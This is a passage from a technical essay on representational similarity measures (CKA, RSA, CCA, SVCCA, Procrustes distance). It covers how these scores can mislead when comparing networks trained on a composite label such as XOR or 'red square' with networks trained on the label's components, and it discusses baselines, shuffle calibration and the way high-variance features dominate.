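Extra activity can lower the score even if it is random noise rather than a label or another feature. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives this effect. If one of two otherwise identical representations also contains strong noise spread over many directions, their CKA falls to at most the order of √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the clean representation and P is the number of inputs. With two dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is around 0.04.

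### RSA on the four input types

With one input of each type, there are six pairs to compare. In four of them, the labels and exactly one component differ. In the other two, the labels agree and both components differ. A ±1 feature that differs between two inputs adds 4 times its variance to their squared Euclidean distance.

| Layer | Labels differ (4 pairs) | Labels agree (2 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
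| L0 | 40 | 0 |
| L1 and C1 | 44 | 8 |
| C0 | 4 | 8 |

Each list contains only two distinct values, which divide the pairs the same way in every list, so the Pearson correlation between any two lists must be +1 or −1. L0 and L1 both have a correlation of +1 with C1 and −1 with C0, so RSA doesn't distinguish between them. It also gives a perfect score to a layer with no component information and the worst possible score to a layer from which both components can be read without error.

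The RSA score between L1 and C0 changes sign when the label's variance, v, crosses 1. In L1, the squared distance between two inputs is 4v + 4 if their labels differ and 8 if their labels match. When v is slightly above 1, pairs with different labels are farther apart and the score is −1; when v is slightly below 1, the order reverses and the score is +1. At v = 1, all six distances are equal and the correlation is undefined. The components are equally easy to decode whether v is slightly above or slightly below 1.

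These scores are so extreme partly because there are only four inputs. Restoring the four diagonal zeros to each distance table and correlating the full tables gives 0.990 for L0–C1, 0.140 for L1–C0 and 0 for L0–C0, exactly the CKA values. This follows from the equivalence Williams proved, because every row in these tables has the same mean, so subtracting the overall mean, as Pearson correlation does, fully centres them.

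Using more inputs of each type has nearly the same effect as including the diagonal, because pairs of the same type then enter the list of distances at 0. With ten inputs of each type, and no variation within a type, ordinary RSA gives 0.990, 0.101 and −0.038. Hermann and Lampinen also used ten inputs per combination of features for RSA on their images of coloured, textured shapes, and they report similar results from CKA and from RSA with Euclidean distance. So in a realistic comparison, RSA will probably go wrong in about the same way as CKA, without the jumps between +1 and −1.

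Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of failure in trained networks. They used RSA to compare many pairs of small fully connected networks, each trained to output two features of varying difficulty. One of the harder features was SUM%2, which is 1 when an odd number of the relevant inputs are 1 (with two inputs this is XOR). Two networks that both computed SUM%2 scored as less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only simple linear features. They shared a computation but had low similarity because other features accounted for more of the variance. The parallel with L1 and C0 is loose because the features here are outputs, not hidden components.

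### CCA and the 99% cut

CCA ignores variance, so it might seem to avoid the problem. The mean canonical correlation, averaged over the dimension of the smaller layer, is:

| Pair | Dimensions | Canonical correlations | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0–C1 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| L1–C1 | 3 and 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| L1–C0 | 3 and 2 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| L0–C0 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |

CCA corrects the low score by giving the pair L1 and C0 a 1, which is right if the claim is that the components are linearly decodable. But it also gives the pair L0 and C1 a 1, which is worse than CKA's 0.990. Squaring the correlations or weighting them, as projection-weighted CCA does, doesn't change either score, because the correlations are all 1.

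The divisor explains both results. Averaging over the smaller dimension measures how much of the smaller layer is linearly present in the larger one. This is the right measure for L1 and C0, where the smaller layer consists of the components. For L0 and C1, the smaller layer is the label, which we would expect to find in C1. Dividing by the larger dimension instead gives 1/3 for L0–C1 and 2/3 for L1–C0. This ranks the two pairs correctly, but 2/3 is too low because L1 contains everything in C0.

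The perfect CCA score for L1 and C0 correctly indicates that the components can be decoded from L1 on these four input types, but it is no evidence that training put them there. Centred activations for four input types can vary in only three independent ways, so an untrained layer with three or more nonlinear units would very likely also score 1 with C0. CCA has the same weakness when units outnumber inputs, and repeating the same four types thousands of times would not fix it.

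At a label variance of 10, the label accounts for 83% of the variance in L1 and each component for 8.3%. SVCCA's 99% rule then keeps all three, and the SVCCA scores equal the CCA scores. As the label variance v grows, the rule drops the components one at a time:

- From v = 98, the label and one component together reach 99/100 of the variance, so the rule drops one direction. Because a and b have equal variance, which direction goes is arbitrary. SVCCA for L1–C0 falls from 1 to 0.5.
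- From v = 198, the label alone reaches 198/200 = 99%. The rule drops both components, and SVCCA for L1–C0 falls to 0.

At v = 198, the label unit's activation varies about 14 times as widely as a component unit's, though a noise-free probe would still read both components perfectly. The score between L1 and C1 stays at 1 throughout, but beyond this point it compares only their labels.

### Taking the label out

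Removing y from every layer leaves nothing in L0, so its CKA is undefined (0/0). In a real network, noise or some unrelated feature would remain. L1 and C1 both become (a, b), the same as C0, so CKA, SVCCA and RSA are all 1 for every pair of these three layers. Removing the label therefore separates the two label-only layers that CKA scored at 0.990 and 1, and raises the 0.140 to 1.

It works this cleanly because y is uncorrelated with a and b, so subtracting everything the label predicts linearly removes nothing from the components. Most labels are correlated with their components.

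### When the label correlates with its components

If the label is instead a AND b, with a and b unchanged, it is true only when both are +1, so one of the four types is positive. The label now provides some information about each component. When it is true, a is always +1, and when it is false, a is −1 in two cases out of three. The best guess of a from the label alone is therefore right 75% of the time.

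The correlation between this label and each component is 1/√3, or 0.577, and its square is 1/3. For a layer that contains only the label, scaled to variance 1, CKA with C0 is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(y,\,(a,b))=\frac{\tfrac13+\tfrac13}{1\times\sqrt{2}}=\frac{\sqrt2}{3}=0.471$$

Under XOR the same comparison gave 0. The only change to the layer is the rule that defines the label. The score of 0.471 is also more than three times the 0.140 that L1 got with C0 under XOR, where both components were fully present.

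Giving the AND label a variance of 10, as before, and rebuilding the other layers around it produces these CKA scores:

| Pair | XOR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| L0–C1 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| L1–C1 | 1 | 1 |
| L1–C0 | 0.140 | 0.571 |
| L0–C0 | 0 | 0.471 |

Under AND, a layer without components scores 0.471 against C0, and keeping both components raises the score only to 0.571. Most of L1's CKA score therefore comes from the label's own correlation with a and b. Comparing with C0 looked safer under XOR because a layer without components scored 0 there.

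On the four input types, with squared distances and the Pearson correlation, the RSA score between the AND label and C0 is exactly 0. In C0, the positive input is at squared distances 4, 4 and 8 from the other three inputs, and the squared distances among those three are also 4, 4 and 8, so the label's grouping of the pairs is unrelated to their distances. CKA can therefore be 0.471 and RSA 0 for the same two layers on the same inputs.

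Removing the label also has a larger effect. It removes a third of each component's variance and makes what remains of a and b negatively correlated. The red-square label is also an AND, with components that are each true for a third of the images. A layer that contains only that label has a CKA of 0.354 with a layer that encodes redness and squareness at equal variance. A score of 0.35 from such a comparison is therefore no evidence that a layer encodes anything beyond the label.

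## Choosing the networks, layers, inputs and baselines

In the XOR example, the layer that kept only the label scored 0.990 against one component-supervised layer and 0 against the other. The choice of component-supervised network can therefore determine the result. There are at least three ways to train such a network.

### The networks

The simplest way to build the component network is to train it on the components alone. In the red-square task, it outputs colour and shape, and its training does not require it to compute the label. A high score is therefore harder to attribute to a shared label, though not impossible, because the red-square label correlates with its components and reaches 0.354 without them. Low scores are hard to interpret with this design, because the label-only network has variance from a label that the component network may lack. In the XOR example, this lowered the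 score to 0.140 even though both components were present.

If the component network is also trained on the label, both networks encode the label. A low score is then somewhat better evidence of a real difference, but a high score means very little. If resources allow, it is worth training component networks both with and without the label, because the two comparisons err in opposite directions.

A third design uses a bottleneck. The first part of the network outputs colour and shape, and the second part computes the label only from those outputs. The researcher then knows that the components are at the bottleneck and that this network gets the label from them. A score against the bottleneck layer has the same weakness as a score against a network trained on the components alone, while the layers just before the output may hold little except the label. It's safer to train the first part on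 its own and then freeze it. If both parts train together, the label's training signal can add extra information about the label to the exact values of the colour and shape outputs.

Whatever the design, the networks should differ only in what they learn to output. That means the same architecture, layer widths and training images, and similar accuracy on the label. (For a network without a label output, the researcher can work out the label from its colour and shape outputs.)

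A difference in accuracy between two networks can go with a lower CKA score. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared the activations and accuracy of 64 pretrained vision models on 23 image datasets. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, larger gaps in accuracy were strongly associated with lower CKA. On ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, the association was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. A set of coloured shapes is probably more like the single-subject datasets, so a label-only network that was trained too briefly could look as if it lacked the components.

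The comparison should include several networks of each kind, because the starting weights also affect the score. *ReSi* uses five networks per group when it compares groups trained in different ways. Five label-only and five component-supervised networks give 25 pairs across the groups and 10 pairs within each group. Each network appears in five of the 25 cross-group scores, so these scores are not independent, and error bars should come from resampling networks rather than pairs.

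### The layers

Researchers often compare last hidden layers. *ReSi* does so by default, and Ciernik and colleagues typically use this layer for supervised models. It may well be the worst choice for component features. A classifier's output is a linear function of its last hidden layer, so training forces the label to be linearly decodable there but doesn't require the layer to retain colour or shape. The usual training loss also keeps falling as the two label classes move further apart, even after the network classifies every example correctly, which tends to increase the variance due to the label.

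Corresponding layers may also sit at different depths, for instance halfway up the label-only network and at the end of the component-supervised one. Comparing only layers at the same depth would miss this, so it is better to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report all the scores. Readers can then see whether a middle layer of the label-only network resembles the late layers of the other network, or whether the only high scores are between early layers, where both networks are still processing the raw image.

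Many papers report only the highest score in the grid. That hides where the match is, and the best of 100 scores is high partly by luck. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives a bound for networks with no relationship at all. If M is the number of layer pairs, μ their average chance score and σ the scale of the chance fluctuations, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}]\ \le\ \mu + C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

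for some constant C. The bound grows slowly with M, but it does grow, and in simulations with random activations the highest score was clearly larger for 128-layer models than for 2-layer ones. A researcher who wants to report a single layer pair should choose it in advance, or choose it on some of the seeds and report the score on the others.

### The inputs

The training set is the most convenient source of inputs, and usually a bad one. Red squares make up only one in nine images when all nine kinds are equally common, so someone building a training set may well add more of them until half the labels are "yes". Suppose the other eight kinds share the remaining half equally. The label's correlation with redness is now 0.77 (it was 0.5), and redness and squareness, which were uncorrelated, have a correlation of 0.47. For a layer that contains only the label, CKA with a layer that encodes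 redness and squareness at equal variance becomes

$$\frac{0.6+0.6}{\sqrt{2+2\times0.467^2}}=0.769$$

where 0.6 is the square of 0.77. With equal numbers of all nine kinds, the same two layers score 0.354. Neither layer has changed, and the score has more than doubled because of the mix of images.

The comparison should therefore use equal numbers of every combination of components, regardless of their proportions in the training set, and break the link between the label and any suspected shortcut. For the pixel-counting network, each shape should be drawn at several sizes, so that a large red circle can have as many red pixels as a square. *ReSi* does something similar when testing whether similarity scores can distinguish networks that rely on different features. Its training sets contain artificial shortcuts that match the label to different degrees, but it computes all activations on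 one fixed test set where the shortcuts are random.

A balanced set may include feature combinations that were absent from the networks' training data. A low score could reflect how the label-only network represents those combinations, which is part of the question, or it could arise because the images are unfamiliar. Reporting scores on the two sets separately helps to distinguish these explanations.

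A score on one set of inputs is a poor guide to the score on another. Ciernik and colleagues computed linear CKA for every pair of their 64 models on each dataset, and the values changed a lot between datasets, most of all for pairs in the middle of the range. The ordering of the pairs was steadier. The pairwise scores on one dataset had an average correlation of 0.756 with those on another (standard deviation 0.124), which still leaves over 40% of the variance in one set of scores unexplained by the other. Ordinary supervised classifiers, the kind of network discussed here, were the least consistent group, and self-supervised models, which learn without labels, were the most consistent. The datasets ranged from pets to medical scans, so scores on two sets of coloured shapes would presumably agree better. Even so, there is no reason to assume that a cut-off such as "above 0.8 counts as similar"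 holds outside the dataset it was tuned on.

Ciernik and colleagues found that linear CKA on ImageNet settled at about 10,000 images, while CKA with a narrow RBF kernel needed about 30,000. Position, size and background should vary across the inputs, because repeating nine pictures to reach 10,000 inputs is not equivalent to using 10,000 different images.

### Baselines

A raw score means little without scores from other pairs of networks on the same inputs for comparison. Four baselines cover most of the alternative explanations.

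| Baseline | What its score measures |
|---|---|
| An untrained network of the same architecture, in place of the label-only network | Similarity due to the images and the architecture, before any learning |
| The same two networks with the rows of one activation matrix shuffled | Similarity due to chance |
| Two component-supervised networks with different seeds, and two label-only networks with different seeds | How high the score goes when both networks learned the same task |
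| A network trained to output the suspected shortcut, in place of the label-only network | Similarity that the shortcut would produce by itself |

The untrained baseline matters because untrained networks can score surprisingly high. The shortcut baseline has a precedent in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), which compares a model with a classifier trained on the suspected attribute. However, it compares the image regions each model relies on, not their activations.

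In a hypothetical example, a label-only network scores 0.80 with a component-supervised network. If a network trained to count red pixels scores 0.79 with the same component-supervised network, the 0.80 is no evidence that the label-only network represents shape. If the pixel counter scores 0.45, and two component-supervised networks with different seeds score 0.83 with each other, the 0.80 is much more suggestive. The gap between pairs is more informative than the raw score, which also depends on the width of the layers, the number and mix of inputs, and the variance that each network gives the label. Comparing two pairs cancels the effects they have in common.

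But it cancels only that. In the XOR example, giving the label less variance was enough to make the layer with both components score lower than the layer with neither. Before trusting a gap between networks' scores, it's worth checking that the label has a similar share of the variance in each network.

*ReSi* also uses relative scores. Three of its six tests check whether networks trained in the same way score higher with each other than with networks trained differently. The paper notes that this avoids having to interpret the raw values, but relies on the groups differing in the intended way. A network trained to count red pixels might have learned something else that works equally well, so its outputs on images of new sizes and shapes also need checking.

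### Why random activations can score high

The shuffled baseline is necessary because ordinary CKA gives unrelated activations scores well above 0 when a layer has many units and the researcher uses few inputs.

CKA compares two tables of dot products between inputs. The diagonal of each table holds the dot product of every input with itself, which is never negative. In a wide layer of random activations, different inputs point in nearly unrelated directions, so the entries off the diagonal are small by comparison. Both tables then look like a bright diagonal on a dark background, and their cosine is high although the networks share nothing. Murphy and colleagues quote an approximation for two random matrices with n inputs and with P₁ and P₂ units, which one can rearrange as

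$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{n+1}{P_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{n+1}{P_2}\right)}}$$

For two layers of 512 random units each, it gives:

| Inputs | Approximate CKA of unrelated layers |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 |

Murphy and colleagues tested the effect by comparing a fixed random matrix, with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units, to others with the same number of inputs and between 10 and 250,000 units. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of units, while debiased CKA stayed near 0. By the approximation, ordinary CKA should be 0.07 at 10 units, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000.

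Debiased CKA sets the diagonal of each table to zero before doing anything else. It then centres the table with slightly different divisors, so that the zeros don't introduce a new bias. For a table K with a zero diagonal, the centred entries are

$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}K_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k}K_{kj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}K_{kl}\qquad(i\neq j)$$

and the diagonal stays at zero. The score is the cosine between the two centred tables. It ranges from −1 to 1, and small negative values are normal for unrelated layers.

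The difference between ordinary and debiased CKA also matters with real data. Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures, including fMRI responses to 720 images. When they shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the response to another, ordinary CKA barely fell for fMRI and did not fall for MEG, a second type of recording. Debiased CKA was about 0 for the shuffled data. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for fMRI and still about 0 for MEG. A researcher using only ordinary CKA would have reported a similarity to the MEG data that debiased CKA did not support. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports a case in which adding noise or shuffling raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

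Real layers usually have lower chance scores than random ones. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) relates the chance level of CKA to a layer's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions its variance is spread over. A 512-unit layer dominated by a yes-or-no label has a low effective dimension, so its chance score is far below the values in the table. Because the bias is likely to differ between the layers of one network, and between a label-only and a component-supervised network of the same width, there is good reason to use debiased CKA routinely, even with thousands of inputs.

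*Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) concludes that corrections can reduce CKA's bias but not remove it entirely, and that they often make the estimates more variable. It traces the bias to products in which the same input or the same neuron appears twice. The bias from repeated neurons is mainly a concern when the recorded units are a small sample of a larger population, as in a brain. In an artificial network, the researcher can usually record every unit.

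The other scores have different chance levels. For unrelated activations simulated in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, RSA stayed near 0 at every width. SVCCA depended little on width because of its truncation. Mean CCA peaked when there were about as many units as inputs, and projection-weighted CCA approached its maximum when there were more units than inputs.

### Calibrating a score against shuffled inputs

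*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* turns the shuffled baseline into a correction that works for any similarity score:

1. Compute the score s for the two activation matrices as usual.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that its inputs no longer match those of the other, and compute the score again. Do this K times. The paper recommends at least 200.
3. Put s and the K shuffled scores in one list, sort it, and find the threshold τ that marks off the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values in ascending order.
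4. Rescale the score so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.33. The procedure also gives a p-value, which is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the raw score s) / (K + 1), where K is the number of shuffles. With 200 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 1/201, or about 0.005. For CKA, the computation takes 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card. Calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA for a single pair of layers, so calibration mainly helps with other scores and with the highest score in a grid.

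To test the highest score in the grid of layer pairs, the researcher has to repeat the selection in every shuffle. Each shuffle applies the same reordering to every layer of one network, recomputes the whole grid and records its highest score. The observed maximum is then compared with other maxima rather than with typical scores. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then picking the best does not work, because that maximum still grew with depth in the simulations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since adopted the whole-grid procedure.

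The paper applied it to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that networks converge on a common representation as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. It compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, taking the best-scoring pair of layers for each. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability. Nearest-neighbour overlap is the average fraction of an input's ten closest inputs that are the same in both networks.

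| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Calibration removed most of the trend in CKA, and with it most of the CKA evidence that better models are more alike, but the trend in shared neighbours survived. All 204 pairs remained significantly above the shuffled level on both kinds of score, so the CKA scores were not all due to chance.

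Shi and colleagues dispute even that. The chance level of a maximum grows with the effective dimension of the layers in the search, and the layers that determine it may not be the ones that produced the real maximum. The correction can therefore lower some models' scores too much. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, calibrating the maximum changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the correlation stayed positive. They consider global convergence an open question. For a comparison of label-only and component-supervised networks, this is another reason to calibrate and report each cell of the grid, or a pair of layers chosen beforehand, and to treat the calibrated maximum as a supplement.

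### What calibration leaves in the score

Calibration removes similarity that would remain if the inputs did not match, so it does not remove similarity due to a shared label. For L0 and C1 in the XOR example, with 250 inputs of each type and no noise, shuffling breaks the match between the labels, and the shuffled scores average about 0.001. The threshold is therefore close to 0, the calibrated score is still 0.990 and the p-value is the lowest possible. The test correctly detects a relation between the two layers, but that relation is the shared label, since L0 contains neither component.

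More inputs, more shuffles or the debiased estimator would not change this, because the estimate is already accurate. They also would not remove similarity that comes from a shortcut both networks encode or from the images themselves. The untrained baseline is still necessary, because even an untrained network can pass on the structure in pictures of coloured shapes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that two unrelated random networks given the same inputs scored 0 after calibration, but those inputs were random noise, which has no such structure.

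When inputs come in groups, the paper recommends restricting the shuffle, for instance by exchanging rows only within a group, because a free shuffle would destroy structure that the null hypothesis should keep. If each group consists of the inputs with one label, the shuffled scores keep the similarity due to the label, and the threshold for L0 and C1 rises from nearly 0 to 0.990.

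## High scores produced by a few high-variance directions

CKA weights each pair of principal components by the product of their variances, so a score can be far above its shuffled threshold and still depend on only a few high-variance directions in each layer. Whether this is misleading in practice depends on how unevenly trained networks divide their variance among features and how much the score falls when a low-variance feature is missing.

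### Which features survive training

Hermann and Lampinen built an image set called Trifeature to see which features a network represents after training. Each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Every combination has 100 versions with different positions and rotations, for a total of 100,000 images. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard image networks, to classify one of the three features and then fitted linear probes for all three features to the upper layers.

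Probes could decode every feature above chance even before training. Colour was the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. Training on one feature made that feature easier to decode, unless probe accuracy was already at ceiling. It made the other two harder to decode, but they stayed above chance even though the task didn't require them.

The result changes when two features predict the label equally well. In one training set, shape and colour were perfectly correlated, so a network could use either. After training, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, but shape was less decodable from two of its layers than before training. When shape and texture were correlated instead, the network favoured shape. In both cases, the favoured feature had been more decodable before training.

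A second, non-visual dataset shows that a network can rely more on the less reliable feature. Each input is a list of 32 ones and zeros. Half carries an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and the other half carries a hard one, an XOR. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time throughout, while Hermann and Lampinen varied the reliability of the easy feature from 50% to 100%. Their five-layer fully connected networks already relied more on the easy feature when it matched the label only 80% of the time. Linear decoders recovered the hard feature reliably only from networks that relied on it, and nonlinear decoders did little better. So a feature that helps predict the label can be close to absent from the layer, and a researcher can't assume that a network trained only on the label has learned every useful component.

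### RSA between networks that learned different features

Hermann and Lampinen then used RSA, with correlation distance, to compare networks with one another. On Trifeature, the average similarity was 0.624 between networks trained on shape, 0.408 between networks trained on texture, and 0.619 between untrained networks. A score of about 0.62 could therefore come from two networks trained on shape or from two untrained ones. Trained networks were also more similar to untrained ones than to networks trained on a different feature.

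Harder features probably produce lower scores because networks can compute them in more than one way. Hermann and Lampinen illustrate this with a network with two hidden units that can compute XOR by either of the two routes described earlier. The distance tables for the two solutions are negatively correlated (exactly −1 with squared Euclidean distances), and their linear CKA is 0.2.

Their most relevant comparison uses the binary dataset and a network trained to output both the easy and the hard feature. Although this network had learned both features, its activations closely resembled, by both CKA and RSA, those of a network that had learned the easy feature, which predicted its label perfectly. Its activations were much less similar to those of a network for which only the hard feature was useful.

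The hard feature still matched the label 90% of the time for the "easy" network, so learning it could have helped that network predict the label. But the easy feature predicted the label perfectly, and the decoding results suggest that networks trained this way retained little information about the hard one.

### Equal accuracy, unequal variance

Lampinen and colleagues (2024) measured the imbalance directly. They trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers to output two independent features. The easy feature is the value of one input, and the hard feature is whether an odd number of four other inputs are 1. The remaining inputs are noise. The networks predicted both features perfectly on inputs outside the training set.

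Lampinen and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained around 5%. Each feature feeds one yes-or-no output through a linear readout, so their role in the output doesn't explain the tenfold gap.

If the two features lie at right angles in the layer and the other network divides its variance the same way, losing the smaller feature would lower CKA by at most about 0.01, as in the redness and squareness example. SVCCA would still keep the hard feature under its 99% rule.

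The principal components showed the same pattern. The first two separated the inputs by the easy feature alone, and the hard feature appeared in the third. Each easy feature that Lampinen and colleagues added to the task moved the hard feature one component lower, so with four easy features it appeared in the sixth. When they kept only the top two components of one network, the network still got the easy feature right every time but fell to chance on the hard one.

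### Why the easy feature dominates

The order of learning partly explains this. The easy feature was at least 98% decodable from an untrained network, and the network learned it almost at once in training. Its variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was rapidly improving on the hard feature, so learning the hard feature made the easy one more dominant. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still overtook the hard one.

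The rest of the gap seems to come from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. Variance share counts only activity that the feature's final value predicts. A network that computes parity from four inputs may also represent intermediate combinations of those inputs, and the parity value doesn't explain the variance they add. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with a separate indicator for every pattern the four inputs can take, which captures any function of them. A large gap remained when the network learned both features together. When it learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more variance than the easy feature's.

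Two other influences matter for labels like "red square":

- **Prevalence.** A feature that was present in 10% of the training inputs explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%.
- **The number of possible values.** In transformers trained on English sentences, features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, explained more variance near the output than two-valued ones, such as whether that noun was plural.

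The red-square label is binary and true for one ninth of the images in a balanced set, while colour and shape each have three equally common values. A component-supervised network that also outputs the label might therefore give the label less variance than the components, at least before its last layers. Nobody seems to have tested this, although measuring it would take only an afternoon.

### Low variance does not mean low importance

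Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a direction holding 5% of the variance can matter much by intervening on one of their networks. For each feature, they took the activation pattern their regression predicted when the feature was present and subtracted the pattern it predicted when the feature was absent. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference while the network processed the test inputs.

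Moving the activations along the easy feature's direction flipped the network's output for that feature on every input and did not change its output for the hard feature. Moving them along the hard feature's direction did the reverse, unless the shift was extremely large. The hard feature's two values lie closer together in the layer, so flipping its output took a smaller shift.

This explains how RSA could rank networks that compute parity as less similar to each other than to networks that compute only simple features. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with cosine distances and with rank correlations, so it does not depend on one choice of distance. The 2025 paper reports a stronger version of this result. Networks trained on several hard features resembled networks trained on several easy features of the same inputs more than they resembled each other, even though the easy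 networks could not solve the hard tasks at all.

That result is a problem for the baseline that compares two component-supervised networks with different seeds. If one component is hard to compute, the two networks may represent it differently and score lower than expected. A label-only network that learned only the easy component could then match or beat the baseline.

### Cases where the easy feature does not dominate

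Researchers cannot assume that colour dominates shape. When Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report colour, texture and shape together, colour accounted for the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks. Shape accounted for the most in ResNets, which add each block's input to its output, although ResNets still learned colour first. This shape bias weakened when the researchers reduced each feature to a yes-or-no answer, and it reversed when the images also contained two objects that the network had to ignore. In fully connected networks with the same kind of shortcut connections, the easy feature still accounted for more variance, so these connections do not fully explain the shape bias.

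Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can also reverse the bias. Fully connected networks trained with the Adam optimiser and a moderate dropout rate ended up slightly favouring the hard feature, but only once training had fully converged. Before that, the easy feature still dominated, even when the networks already got the hard feature right on 90–95% of new inputs. Networks trained with plain gradient descent or AdaGrad favoured the easy feature throughout, as did transformers trained on letter sequences with dropout. Lampinen and colleagues expect easy-feature dominance to be more typical of large networks, since most stop training well before full convergence.

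Which feature explains the most variance also depends on the layer. In transformers that classified strings of nested brackets, the identity of the first bracket explained the most variance near the output, but nesting depth, a structural feature, explained the most at the end of the encoder, the part that reads the input. It therefore helps to measure how much variance each component explains in every layer of both networks before interpreting the scores. This takes one regression per component and layer.

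### How close this comes to a label and its components

These experiments compare networks trained on one feature with networks trained on several, and each feature a network is trained on has its own output. None of them compares a network trained on a composite label with one trained on the label's components. In a network trained only on the label, colour and shape are useful only for computing the label.

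The evidence therefore applies most directly to the component-supervised network, which outputs several features. One of these features will probably dominate its representation. Suppose that feature is colour, and that the label-only network learned only colour because every red object in the training images is a square. The pair would then closely match Hermann and Lampinen's two-feature and easy-feature networks, and a high score would be expected even though the label-only network did not learn shape.

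There is less evidence about the label-only network. Parity can stand in for a composite label, with the individual inputs as its components. The regression on all input patterns shows that, in a network trained to output parity, those inputs explain variance beyond what parity explains. Hermann and Lampinen could also decode a single input with about 80% accuracy from networks whose label did not depend on that input's half of the list. But these components are raw inputs, which even an untrained network passes on to some extent, whereas a network has to compute shape from pixels. Neither study trained a network to output the individual inputs and compared it with the parity network. That comparison would be the closest analogue and would take little compute.

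### Deleting directions until a score reacts

If trained networks often leave useful features in low-variance directions, a good similarity score should fall noticeably when those directions are removed. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested this in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 units each. They deleted principal components from a layer, starting with those of lowest variance, and measured the distance between the original layer and the remaining components. They also trained a linear probe on those components to tell positive from negative sentences.

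They treated a distance as noticeable if it exceeded the distance between BERT models that differ only in their random seed. A smaller change would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between networks. This standard makes sense for comparing label-only and component-supervised networks, which always differ in more than one feature.

For the last layer, the probe was right 80% of the time before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

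| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The CKA score changed little until all but about 23 of the 768 components had been deleted. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The information about sentiment was mostly in directions that had almost no effect on the score.

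Projection-weighted CCA looks best in this table, but it has the opposite weakness of responding to small directions, including those that vary at random between seeds. Ding and colleagues found that it placed the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of the same model. CKA could distinguish the matching layer in another model from layers three positions away, and Procrustes distance could do so at four or five positions.

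They then turned these tests into a benchmark. For a large set of networks, they checked whether those at a greater distance from a high-performing reference network also differed more from it in some measured ability. The table gives Spearman rank correlations for the language models, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| What varied | Ability measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
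|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe, matching questions to answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer | Probe, sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe, sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Both training seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Both training seeds | Accuracy on numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

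CKA does slightly better than projection-weighted CCA and Procrustes distance when the networks differ by layer, and clearly worse when they differ by deleted components. Procrustes distance is never the worst of the three. CKA and Procrustes distance did about equally well on image networks, where projection-weighted CCA was unavailable because there were fewer inputs than units.

The HANS row is the most relevant to shortcuts. HANS contains sentence pairs that a model gets wrong if it treats shared words as evidence of shared content. The 100 models in this test had similar accuracy on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on this part of HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances computed only on ordinary sentences still correlated with that HANS accuracy. This led Ding and colleagues to revise their initial assumption that differences between seeds are noise, because some evidently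 reflect how a model will behave on unusual inputs. However, a rank correlation of about 0.5 is far too weak to identify a shortcut in a single network, and the last two rows show that it can fall almost to zero.

### Procrustes distance

The distance that remains after the best rotation takes only a few steps to calculate:

1. Centre both activation matrices, then divide each by its Frobenius norm so that both have the same total variance. If the layers differ in width, add columns of zeros to the narrower one.
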